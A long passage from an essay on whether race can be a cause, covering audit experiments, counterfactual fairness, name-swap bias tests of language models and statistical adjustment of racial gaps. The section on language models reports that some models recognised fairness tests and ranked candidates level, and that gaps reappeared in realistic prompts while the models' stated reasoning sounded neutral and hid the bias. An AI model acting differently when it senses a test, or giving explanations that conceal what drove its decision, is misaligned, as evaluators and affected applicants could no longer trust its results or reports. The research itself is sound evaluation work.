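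Marcellesi argues against premise 1 that what matters is whether things could have been otherwise, which does not depend on whether anybody could run an experiment to change them. Marcellesi also describes a hypothetical experiment in which, thirty days after conception, scientists assign embryos their biological traits at random by genetic engineering, and their social surroundings by swapping the embryos between mothers. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but Holland's rule does not rule it out on either ground.

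Marcellesi concedes that the experiment fails if a person's race depends on who their biological parents are, as it did under the one-drop rule. The experiment is more convincing for observed race, which is what employers react to.

Even if the experiment succeeded, it would measure the combined effect of an entire upbringing, including schooling. The coefficient of −3 compares workers with the same education, so it would not estimate that effect. Marcellesi's claim that race has effects is therefore compatible with Zuberi's claim that analysts have misread this number.

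Marcellesi also argues directly that race can be a cause. The example is an imaginary society with two racial groups, A and B, and a single employer who sets every wage. The As earn 30 per cent less than the Bs in equivalent jobs, although the two groups are alike in everything else that affects pay. The natural explanation for why a particular A earns less is that she is an A and the employer thinks the work of As is worth 30 per cent less. Had she been a B, she would have earned more. Anyone who denies that race is a cause has to give up this explanation.

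This objection is awkward for Zuberi because he wants researchers to expose discrimination. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) write in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race caused her to be treated worse. If race never causes anything, there is no direct racial discrimination in that sense. The best-known solution is to treat an employer's perception of race as the cause, which Marcellesi rejects as ad hoc.

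Holland's proposal gives Zuberi another way to explain a racial pay gap without treating race as a cause. The treatment is the employer's pay rule. If Bs earn $20 an hour, As earn $14, and everyone would earn $20 under an equal rule, then the biased rule lowers each A's wage by $6 and leaves each B's wage unchanged. The employer could have adopted either rule, so each worker has a meaningful potential wage under both, with race held fixed. The employer's decision therefore accounts for the whole gap.

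It does not quite answer Marcellesi. If someone asks why the rule costs this woman $6 and costs her colleague nothing, the answer still has to mention that she is an A. The wages are the same whether we call that fact a cause or a condition on which the rule's effect depends. Zuberi has good reason to prefer an explanation that names the rule, since the employer can change it. But that is a reason for choosing which explanation to give, and it doesn't prove that an explanation citing her being an A is false.

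### Causes that nobody can manipulate

The philosopher Clark Glymour published a comment on Holland's article in 1986. In 2014 he and Madelyn Glymour returned to the subject in a commentary called *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, places them among those who think race is a cause in some way that does not depend on manipulation.

Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2016), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, call the controversy over race "something of a storm in a teacup" for epidemiologists. Philosophers want to know what it means to say that one thing causes another, and it would be strange to exclude race from a general statement of that kind. Epidemiologists usually want a figure that their data can justify. The claim that a group of white people would have had a 20 per cent lower risk of some disease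 had they been Afro-Caribbean, for example, is meaningful only under further conditions.

The Glymours may be right that race is a cause in general. But an analyst who calls a regression coefficient an effect of race is putting a number on that effect, and has to explain what "had they been Black" means. Zuberi complains that analysts rarely explain this.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained in more detail how something can be a cause when nobody can manipulate it. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, answers two epidemiologists, Hernán and Taubman, who had argued that the effect of obesity on death is not well defined. Their reason was that losing weight by dieting may change a person's chances differently from losing the same weight by exercise. Pearl replies that they have confused a condition with the means of bringing it about. He writes

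P(death | do(obesity = x))

for the probability of death if obesity were set to level x and nothing else changed except what responds to obesity. Without the "do", the expression would give the death rate among people who happen to be at that level, who may also be older or poorer. Pearl imagines nature making the change with delicate surgery that no human could perform. He compares obesity to the air pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of air, but drivers can still ask how pressure affects the ride.

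Pearl holds that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. In his example, hormone levels and height respond to sex. *Causal inference*, an article for epidemiologists, applies the same definition to ethnicity. In Marcellesi's imaginary society, wages respond to whether a worker is an A or a B, so race would be a cause there. If Pearl is right, manipulability is not a general test of what can be a cause, and Zuberi's second argument loses its main premise.

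It is less clear what "do(race = white)" would set. Pearl accepts that obesity is a collection of factors, but a doctor could list them as amounts of fat in particular places, and pressure has an exact physical definition. Race could mean ancestry, self-classification or observed race, and these may differ for the same person.

Constructivists face a further difficulty, because if being Black in the United States consists partly of receiving certain treatment, some of what Pearl would count as a response to race is already part of race. His article mentions race only in passing and does not address this problem. So his argument defeats the general rule Zuberi relies on, but it does not identify a definite effect for the coefficient to measure.

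### Withholding judgement

Tolbert proposes that researchers should not try to decide whether race is a cause. *Causal agnosticism* is the view that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on this question. It concerns what researchers can know and takes no position on what race is. Tolbert's first premise is that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on a causal hypothesis when it has many unmeasured confounders. The second is that every hypothesis that race causes something has many unmeasured confounders. Tolbert describes two problems that support the second premise.

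One is a failure of positivity, the requirement that people of every background have some chance of being in each of the groups under comparison:

Pr(A = a | X = x) > 0

Here A is the race variable and X stands for background characteristics. In the invented wage table, worker 8 is the only Black worker with four years of education after high school. If we remove worker 8 and rerun the regression, the remaining seven workers give exactly the same equation, including the −3. The data now include no Black worker with that much education, but a reader could not tell this from the equation. Its estimate of $25 for such a worker therefore depends on assuming that the racial gap is the same at every level of education.

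Tolbert argues that severe discrimination produces such gaps in the data. In the American South before the Civil War, enslaved people could not hold privileged positions, so nobody can compare them with white people who did. The gaps are smaller today, since there are rich Black neighbourhoods and poor white ones. This creates a dilemma for constructivists who think that a society creates races by ranking them, because the more thoroughly a society ranks its races, the harder it becomes to measure the effects of race there. Tolbert infers that reducing inequality would also improve the evidence, and counts this as another reason for reparations. This is close to Zuberi's view that society must be deracialised before the data can be.

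The other problem is that race is an ambiguous variable. Medical researchers once studied how total cholesterol affects heart disease, but the total combines one kind that raises the risk with another that lowers it. Two diets could reduce the total by the same amount and affect the heart differently. In the same way, "Black" covers both a recent Nigerian immigrant, who may have benefited from selective immigration rules, and an American whose ancestors were enslaved. Tolbert suggests studying narrower variables, such as specific ancestry, immigration history and wealth.

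One could object that income and neighbourhood are mediators and so do not belong in X, in which case positivity does not fail. Tolbert replies that wealth and status also help to form and maintain racial categories, so the influence runs in both directions. The case of Brazil gives this reply some support.

The second premise is still too broad. Ambiguity differs from confounding, since the two kinds of cholesterol are parts of the total and do not influence it from outside. The premise is also meant to hold for every outcome, but Marcellesi's imaginary society leaves little room for doubt, because the two groups there are alike in everything else that affects wages. The same would be true of a real employer with a written rule to pay Black workers less. Agnosticism is sensible for most survey data but too cautious for cases like these.

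Someone with no opinion on whether race can be a cause would still agree with Zuberi that nobody should label the −3 in the wage equation "the effect of race", though they could not join him in saying that race cannot be a cause. This agnosticism gives his practical advice a firmer basis than either of his own arguments does, because it requires no view about the human genome or about whether a worker could have been of another race.

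## Studies and fairness tests that change a person's race on paper

A job applicant cannot apply once as a Black person and once as a white person, but an employer can receive the same application under two different names. British researchers were sending out matched applications by 1970. In the language of potential outcomes, the employer receives the treatment, which is the name. Any employer could have received the other version, so both outcomes are well defined and the experiment satisfies Holland's rule. It also suits Zuberi's purposes because it measures how employers behave, not what applicants are like. Researchers still disagree about what they change when they change the name, and whether the result is an effect of race.

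### Two hiring experiments

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. To choose the names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names that were much more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records, because respondents did not see them that way. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and the researchers randomly chose which résumé in each pair carried a Black name.

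| Résumés | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, Black names | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 |
| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 |

A white name increased callbacks by about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials helped the white applicants, but the improvement for Black applicants was too small to distinguish from chance.

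For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The economists could identify 23 companies as discriminators while expecting to be wrong about roughly one of them.

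A name can also suggest a person's class. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how Black or white a name sounds. They checked whether names common among the children of less educated mothers received fewer callbacks, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues compared individual first names within each race and sex, and found no more variation than chance could produce. These checks make it likely that employers were reacting mainly to race, although failing to find differences between names does not prove there are none.

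### What a change of name changes

One answer is that the experimenter changes what the employer believes. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) traces this account to a 2011 article by James Greiner and Donald Rubin. They take the cause to be the decision-maker's perception of race, starting from the moment it first forms. The name is only a means of producing that perception, and it may fail. Suppose a fifth of the employers in Boston and Chicago never noticed the names and treated everyone alike. The 3.2-point gap would then be the average of no gap among those employers and a 4-point gap among the rest.

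Weinberger objects that perception cannot simply replace race in a causal explanation. Discrimination at school may leave a Black applicant with fewer qualifications, and the employer who reads her application did not cause that. Greiner and Rubin could reply that teachers and officials perceived her race too. But their explanation would then need a long series of perceptions by different people, and an experiment on employers changes only the last one.

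The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow prefer to divide race into parts. They compare it to a bundle of sticks, where each stick is an element such as a name, a skin tone or a way of speaking. An experimenter cannot change a person's race as a whole but can often change one element. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) recommend choosing an element that is relevant to the research question, closely tied to race, and open to change. Surnames can meet these conditions. About 90 per cent of Americans called Washington are Black, and 98 per cent of those called Yoder are white.

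This account fits the experiments well but leaves out the reason for choosing those names. Replacing "Emily" with "Anne" would also change an applicant's name, and nobody would call the result an effect of race. Weinberger concludes that the name is a signal of race, not a part of it. The experimenter changes the signal to what it would probably have been if the applicant had been of another race, and observes the outcome. The change is informative because the names are associated with race outside the experiment.

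Weinberger compares this to the art market. A buyer may pay a high price for a painting because it is authentic. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test this, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity matters only because of how people value art, but it is still different from the label.

On the perception account, a white applicant suffers racial discrimination if an employer rejects him after mistaking him for Black. On Weinberger's signal account he may not, because the signal did not match his race, a result Weinberger concedes may be controversial. The perception account seems better here, since the employer behaved exactly as he would have towards a Black applicant. The signal account better explains why the researchers picked the name "Lakisha" and rejected "Jerome".

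The accounts also predict different results when researchers repeat an experiment with another cue, such as a club membership instead of a name.

| Account | What the 3.2 points measure | Why another cue might give a different gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The effect of believing that an applicant is Black, diluted by employers who miss the cue | It produces the belief more or less reliably |
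| Bundle | The effect of one element of race | It is a different element, so there is no reason to expect the same gap |
| Signal | The effect of race insofar as it reaches the employer through the name | One of the cues tracks race badly or carries other information |

### Whether the rest of the application stays the same

All three accounts assume that the experimenter changes something racial and holds the rest of the page constant. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this assumption reduces race to its outward signs, such as skin colour, and that a constructivist should reject it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, develop the objection with the example of a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people after an arrest. Researchers usually define the effect of perceived race as

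E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

Y is the decision to charge, D is the race the prosecutor perceives (b for Black, w for white), X is everything else in the file, and E means the average over many cases. The formula treats D and X as separate pieces of information. Suppose X includes a clean record. A prosecutor who knows that the police arrest Black people more often may find a clean record more surprising, and more impressive, in a Black defendant. The prosecutor would then learn different things from the same record depending on the defendant's race.

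Adding detail to the files does not solve this. If both give the place of arrest as Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, the prosecutor expects to find the Black defendant there but not the white one. Matching the place of arrest therefore makes the defendants differ in how unusual their presence there seems.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a researcher must make a moral decision about which similarities entitle two people to equal treatment. Suppose that, among defendants with the same number of earlier arrests, prosecutors charge white defendants more often than Black defendants. Someone who thinks that equal records deserve equal treatment will see discrimination against white people. Someone else may look at the same data and see no discrimination, because they think it fair to give an arrest less weight when the police arrest members of the defendant's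 group too readily.

The hiring results offer some support for Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account of perception. Employers rewarded better credentials much more under a white name than under a Black one, as they might if the name affected what the credentials meant to them. But the same pattern could appear if employers judged race and credentials separately and then combined the two judgements. Most statisticians would call this an interaction. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the word because it implies that two separate things come together, but callback rates cannot show which description is right.

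Their objection also leaves the central finding intact. The names were assigned at random, so they caused the difference in callbacks, however employers interpreted the rest of the résumé. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the statistics alone justify calling this difference discrimination, but they do not dispute that the names caused it or that such experiments have exposed discrimination. In hiring, the missing moral premise is easy to supply, since few people would defend giving an applicant fewer chances because her name is Lakisha. Agreeing on a moral premise for prosecutors is much harder.

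### Replies from constructivists

Weinberger answers Kohler-Hausmann with her own example, an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else must step off the pavement for them. Kohler-Hausmann says that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would misunderstand the society. Weinberger agrees that the cape does not explain why Royals have privileges. But putting a cape on a commoner and watching the other pedestrians is still a good way to find out whether people treat Royals differently. Giving up such tests would be hard, because a person's claim of discrimination is weaker if she would have been treated the same way had she belonged to another race.

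The economist Evan Rose, who helped run the experiment on 108 companies, accepts more of the objection. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, proposes a model in which decision-makers use what they observe to judge both what race someone is and whether to hire that person. Race is therefore "in the eye of the beholder", and researchers should measure how large a racial difference the decision-maker sees. Rose calls this difference the *first stage*.

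The name a researcher chooses can change how much discrimination an experiment finds. According to birth records, about 80 per cent of girls named Bria, and of girls named Tamika, are Black. But when the sociologist Michael Gaddis asked people about the names, close to 90 per cent associated Tamika with being Black, and fewer than 30 per cent did so for Bria. Brias' mothers are also much more likely than Tamikas' to have been to college. If an employer's callback rate fell by 4 points whenever he took an applicant to be Black, and everyone took the comparison name to be white, an experiment with Tamika would find a gap of about 3.6 points, and one with Bria a gap of less than 1.2. Someone who looked only at the race variable would think the results came from two employers, one three times as biased as the other.

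Credentials can shrink the first stage too. In Rose's example, the social difference between an Emily and a Latisha may be much smaller when both graduated from Harvard with the highest honours in mathematics. An experiment that used only such applicants could find a small gap because employers saw less of a racial difference between them, rather than because employers cared less about race.

Rose agrees with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that no experiment can vary race alone, and that researchers need a view about what ought to matter to an employer. But the first stage turns part of a philosophical dispute into something a survey can measure.

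A causal model normally requires variables that can be changed separately. If a person's name is part of what constitutes their race, race and name cannot both be variables in the same model. Mossé and colleagues try to solve this problem with *causal abstraction*, which describes one situation at two levels of detail. Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. One can say that it pecked because the object was crimson, or because it was red. Nobody tries to change whether the object is red while keeping it crimson, because crimson is a shade of red.

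An *alignment* is a rule that links the two levels, for example by counting both crimson and scarlet as red. The general description is good if the experimenter's choice of shade does not matter. Replacing crimson with turquoise should stop the pecking, and so should replacing scarlet with cyan, so "red" and "blue" are enough to predict the result. Similarly, race is a general description of many particular social and physical facts, and changing someone's race means changing some of those facts.

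This condition makes the approach partly testable, and the comparison of first names by Kline and colleagues is direct evidence on whether it is met. Whether "Black name" is a good general description of the cause depends on whether distinctively Black names, such as Tamika and Bria, all have about the same effect on employers.

Anyone using the alignment still has to state what race consists of. Someone who thinks of race as ancestry could leave out the beliefs about arrests that matter to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, while a constructivist could include them. Mossé and colleagues accept that this is partly a moral choice and say their framework makes the choice explicit. They show that a constructivist can consistently call race a cause, which Zuberi denies, but they leave open which changes count as a change of race.

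### Counterfactual fairness

In 2017 the computer scientist Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a test for software that also imagines a person with a different race. A program has *counterfactual fairness* if it would give each person the same result had that person belonged to another group. For a Black applicant with characteristics x, this means

P(Ŷ_Black = y | X = x, Black) = P(Ŷ_white = y | X = x, Black)

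Ŷ is the program's output, and the subscript is the race that the test assigns to the applicant. The applicant is Black on both sides of the equation. The right side is the output the program would have given if this same person had been white and everything that depends on race had changed accordingly.

A small causal graph shows how this differs from changing a name:

- race → name → score
- race → education → score
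- background → education

Each arrow means that one thing affects the next, and "background" covers whatever affects education but does not depend on race. Suppose that an invented hiring program ignores names and gives 10 points for each year of education after high school. Suppose also that unequal schools cost Black applicants two years of education on average, so that

education = background − 2 × (Black)

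The test of a Black applicant with two years of education has three steps.

1. Work out the background. Two years of education and a loss of two years imply a background of 4.
2. Set the applicant's race to white and keep the background at 4.
3. Recalculate. Education rises to 4 years, and the score rises from 20 to 40.

The program fails the counterfactual fairness test, but it would pass a name-swap test because the applicant would have two years of education and a score of 20 under any name. A program that scored the applicant's background instead would give 40 points in either case, so it would be counterfactually fair.

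Counterfactual fairness therefore covers unequal schooling, which a name-swap test leaves out, but somebody has to supply the figure of two years. That figure will usually come from comparing the education of Black and white people, which makes it a race coefficient like the −3 in the wage equation. Zuberi's complaint then applies in full, because the test treats an association between race and education as the effect race would have on one individual. A name-swap test needs no such figure, since the experimenter changes the name directly.

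*Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?*, a critique of such models, also raises the problem that racism pushes some people to assimilate. For example, an engineer might delete her membership of a society for Black engineers from her résumé to avoid discrimination. A program that sees only the edited résumé may give her the same score as a similar white engineer. The modeller could record this result as fair, although she removed a qualification because of racism.

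### Name swaps in language models

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text in response to requests. Researchers can give it the same job application thousands of times under different names, which they could never do with a human recruiter.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the largest recent test that changes only the name. They used about 6,000 real job advertisements to build 24,024 pairs of candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview. The table gives five of the results. A positive gap means that candidates with white names received more interviews.

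| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (could be chance) |

GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, whereas random variation alone would have split them about evenly. The difference of 510 is 2.12 per cent of all pairs tested, almost the same size as the gap among large American employers.

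None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black names slightly. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they trained newer models to avoid bias, and later came closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but the researchers included only one older model and did not test the effect of the training.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated candidates, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. The researchers had planned 36 comparisons between racial groups. About two of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, so they corrected for this, and no difference remained significant. Shortlisting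 rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

A null result is informative only if the test could have found a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added artificial gaps to their medical rankings to see whether the analysis would detect them. It reliably detected gaps of a quarter of a position or more, but not the smallest ones. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than about a twentieth of a position, but they could not rule out penalties of similar size in lending or medicine.

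Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models share a well-documented bias among doctors, who give Black patients less treatment for pain than white patients. They ran 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 invented cases, and indicated race by stating it or by using a name. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, and all the differences in estimated pain were equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker. In the smaller of their two studies, they could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient. The same white man received the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of responses from one configuration and 93 per cent from another.

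Young and Matthews also stress that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. If 9 answers in 100 change when the request is repeated, finding that 9 in 100 change when the name is changed is weak evidence that the name matters. Researchers need to measure this background variation first, or check whether the changes favour one group.

### How the request affects the gap

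These results don't rule out significant racial bias in recent models. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the models could usually identify a fairness test. When a request showed one application under four names, the models ranked all four candidates level every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of cases. They also ranked candidates level when only a hobby differed, so the ties may simply reflect identical applications. Either way, such a test provides little evidence of how a model would rank real candidates, who are never identical.

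Adding realistic detail to a test can also make a gap reappear. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias when they used simple hiring requests with instructions not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Racial and gender gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The justifications in the models' written reasoning sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

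Karvonen and Marks could also look inside some of the models, which represent text as long lists of numbers. They averaged the lists for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the averages as a "race direction". During the hiring task, they moved each list to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The gaps usually fell below 1 point, and always below 2.5.

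They used the same method on a different cue. They removed names and added membership of an alumni network from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory. A college also signals prestige and region, and Bertrand and Mullainathan had avoided affiliations for similar reasons. Yet moving the race direction, which came from unrelated texts, also reduced the gap between the two pairs of colleges. This is good evidence that the college worked partly as a signal of race, and researchers cannot get equivalent evidence from a human recruiter. It is not conclusive, because the direction may also carry whatever else the original texts associated with race.

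In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) varied several signals of identity at once. They gave each of 2,484 résumés 12 identities, with different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions, and asked five mostly older models for salary estimates. Every model gave higher estimates for the male versions, but differences by race were less consistent. They also tested whether the models identified the intended race, a check close to Rose's first stage. Four models identified the Black versions as intended in at least 98.5 per cent of cases but the white versions in only 8 per cent, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. The comparison was therefore often between a candidate the model classified as Black and one whose race it did not classify.

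### Whether the models respond to race

If a model responded to race itself, different cues for the same race should have similar effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They told three models that the user was Black or white, or implied it through a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. For each request, they measured how much the cue changed the answer from the one the model gave without a cue. They calculated how closely these changes matched across cues, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

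| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |

The kind of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. A Black name and a white name changed the answers in nearly the same way, while a Black name and a statement that the user was Black had less similar effects. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues produced more favourable answers for Black users than for white users, and others produced less favourable ones.

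On the bundle account, this is unsurprising, because each cue is a different element of race. A defender of the perception account would ask how strongly each cue conveyed race to the model, and Tonneau and colleagues found that this explained part of the variation. The rest came from features of language that the cues carried along with race, which the signal account would call contamination. The findings are most awkward for anyone who wants to describe these models with a single race variable. The models' responses depend on which cue the experimenter uses, so in the terms of causal abstraction, "race" is a poor general description of what they respond to. It may better describe what human employers respond to, at least when the cue is a name.

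A name-swap test that finds no gap supports only the conclusion that these names made no detectable difference to how this model responded to this request. The model might still respond to an applicant's college or way of writing. It might also score applicants on qualifications that are unequally distributed because schools are unequal, and changing a name doesn't change those qualifications.

A gap is stronger evidence, because the researcher knows that the name or other cue produced it. But the gaps that favour Black candidates show why Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want the moral premise stated. Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. Someone else might argue that an applicant who probably faced more obstacles deserves more credit for the same record. American employment law is fairly clear on this question. Kline and colleagues note that an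 employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has nominally violated the Civil Rights Act, but that is a legal rule, which name-swap experiments cannot establish.

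## What statistical adjustment does to a racial gap

Most research on racial gaps uses records of real people, who differ in age, schooling, income and address as well as in race. Unlike the names in a résumé experiment, these differences aren't assigned at random. To account for them, researchers *control*, or adjust, for a factor by comparing people who are alike in that respect.

In the invented wage table, controlling for education amounts to comparing workers within each level of schooling:

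| Years of education after high school | White average | Black average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| 4 | $28 | $25 | $3 |
| All workers | $24 | $19 | $5 |

Suppose Black workers earn $5 less than white workers, and the gap falls to $3 when an analyst controls for education. Reporting only the $3 doesn't show that the other $2 is fair or unrelated to race. If education is a mediator, meaning that racial stratification affects pay partly through education, then controlling for it hides one way stratification lowers Black workers' pay.

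More controls can hide more of the gap. Controlling for each worker's type of job might reduce the $3 gap to $1, and also controlling for neighbourhood might reduce it to nothing. Lily Hu argues in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) that this makes the "direct effect" of race ambiguous. Two analysts may agree that employers steer Black workers into worse jobs, yet report different direct effects because only one lists the type of job as a separate variable. In Hu's view, that choice is a claim about what race is and what counts as discrimination.

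Hu is right that the analyst cannot make this choice from the data. But the figures are not arbitrary once the analyst has stated a question. An analyst who asks whether employers pay Black workers less for the same job needs to control for the job, but that control gives the wrong answer if the question is how much less Black workers earn overall.

Controlling for a consequence can also distort the gap that remains. Scientific American's *How to Study Racial Disparities* compares it to studying whether smoking kills while controlling for lung cancer. This control removes one of the main ways smoking kills, and it compares smokers who escaped cancer, who may be unusually healthy, with ordinary non-smokers.

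Yet some adjustments reveal a gap. Black Americans are younger on average than white Americans, so a comparison of COVID-19 deaths that ignored age would understate the difference in risk. Scientific American reports that Black Americans were 3.7 times as likely as white Americans to die of the disease early in the pandemic, taking age into account.

### Ambulance crews and the missing 60 per cent

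*The Race Variable* (2025), by the McGill University epidemiologist Jay Kaufman, is about how such adjustments misrepresent inequality. Jason Gurney reviewed the book in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* (*The race variable*, 2026). In a post introducing the book, *Jay S. Kaufman on The Race Variable*, Kaufman examines a study of American emergency care by McAdam, Prins and colleagues (2025), *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Prehospital Restraint Use and Sedation*. In the study's raw counts, as Kaufman reports them, emergency workers both physically restrained and sedated 1.9 per cent of Black patients and 1.0 per cent of white patients.

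The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ratio of the two groups' odds is therefore

(0.019 / 0.981) / (0.010 / 0.990) ≈ 1.9

so the odds were about 90 per cent higher for Black patients. McAdam and colleagues reported an adjusted ratio of 1.30, and a policy blog passed this on to its readers as 30 per cent higher odds.

The paper's abstract confirms the adjusted ratio of 1.30 and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.55, well below the raw ratio of 1.9. McAdam and colleagues studied ambulance crews, not the emergency room visits Kaufman describes, and his figure of 12 million is the size of the whole database. Crews restrained or sedated 3,799 patients, or 7.1 per cent of those with behavioural health emergencies, which implies about 53,500 such cases. Kaufman also attributes the entire drop from 1.9 to 1.3 to the controls,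 but part of it could arise because regression software normally leaves out anyone with a missing entry, such as an unrecorded weight.

The table asks of each control whether racial stratification could have produced the difference that it removes.

| Control | Could racial stratification have produced the difference? |
|---|---|
| Age | Mostly not, although a group that dies younger has fewer old members |
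| Sex | Not at birth, but bystanders may be quicker to call for help when a Black man is in distress |
| Weight | Partly, because it depends on diet and income |
| Place of the incident | Often, because people with poor housing or none are more likely to have a crisis in public |
| City or countryside | Largely, because segregation and migration shaped where Black families live |
| Alcohol or drugs | Partly, through poverty and access to treatment; a crew may also suspect drugs more readily in some patients |

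Kaufman does not show which of these controls did the most to shrink the gap. For sex, he compares Black patients (54 per cent men) with Asian patients (48 per cent). For alcohol and drugs, he compares white patients (19 per cent) with Native Americans (33 per cent). We cannot tell from either comparison how much the control affects the gap between Black and white patients.

Kaufman says that adjusting for a factor "excuses" it. This is fair when a reader takes 30 per cent to be the whole disparity. But a factor produced by stratification can still be a sensible control. A supervisor who wants to know whether crews treat equally intoxicated patients differently by race has to compare patients in the same condition, but a health department that wants to know how often Black patients go through this ordeal needs the raw figures.

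*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in EMS Use of Restraints and Sedation* (Bongiorno, Peters and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 661,307 ambulance encounters, found almost the same adjusted result. Psychiatric News (2025) gives the ratio for being both restrained and sedated as 1.31. The agreement between the studies makes the adjusted figure more credible as an estimate of the adjusted gap, but it doesn't make the figure a better description of what happened to patients.

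Bongiorno and colleagues also found that the use of restraint and sedation varied between ambulance agencies. If agencies in Black neighbourhoods restrained all their patients more often, controlling for the agency would remove that part of the gap. Police transport can be a mediator in the same way. Chang-Sing, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Patient Restraint in Emergency Departments*, estimated that it may account for 11 per cent of the disparity in physical restraint that Black patients experience in emergency departments. Comparing only patients brought in by police would leave out that 11 per cent.

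### Whether race has confounders

Under a common rule, researchers should control for confounders but not mediators. This rule is hard to apply to race. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* quotes Kaufman and the epidemiologist Richard Cooper, who argue that a person's race is fixed before anyone measures their income or health, and that in a racially stratified society "all of these factors are downstream". If they are right, almost every variable that researchers typically control for is a mediator.

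The same article suggests that a family's economic position at a child's birth may confound the comparison, because history shaped both that position and the child's racial classification. An adult's income is more likely to be a mediator. The article also warns that controlling for income can cause errors in either direction. It can hide harm that reaches people through low income. But income is also an incomplete measure of economic position, since families with the same income may have very different savings, so the remaining gap may look peculiar to race when it partly reflects wealth.

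Loux and Wankum (2026) show in *Does Race have Confounders?* that mistaking many common variables for confounders can bias estimates of racial effects. *Reply to "Does race have confounders?"* objects that without a clearly stated research question, nobody can say which variables are confounders or whether adjustment is necessary. The objection seems right. Someone checking whether an employer breaks an equal pay law needs to control for education, but the same control would mislead someone measuring how much poorer Black workers are.

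### VanderWeele and Robinson's interpretation

VanderWeele and Robinson (2013), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, show that, under certain assumptions, the adjusted coefficient on race measures how much of a racial gap would remain if the groups had the same distribution of some other factor, such as education.

For the eight invented workers, the calculation has three steps.

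1. Find the average wage of Black workers at each level of education. It is $17 with no further education and $25 with four years.
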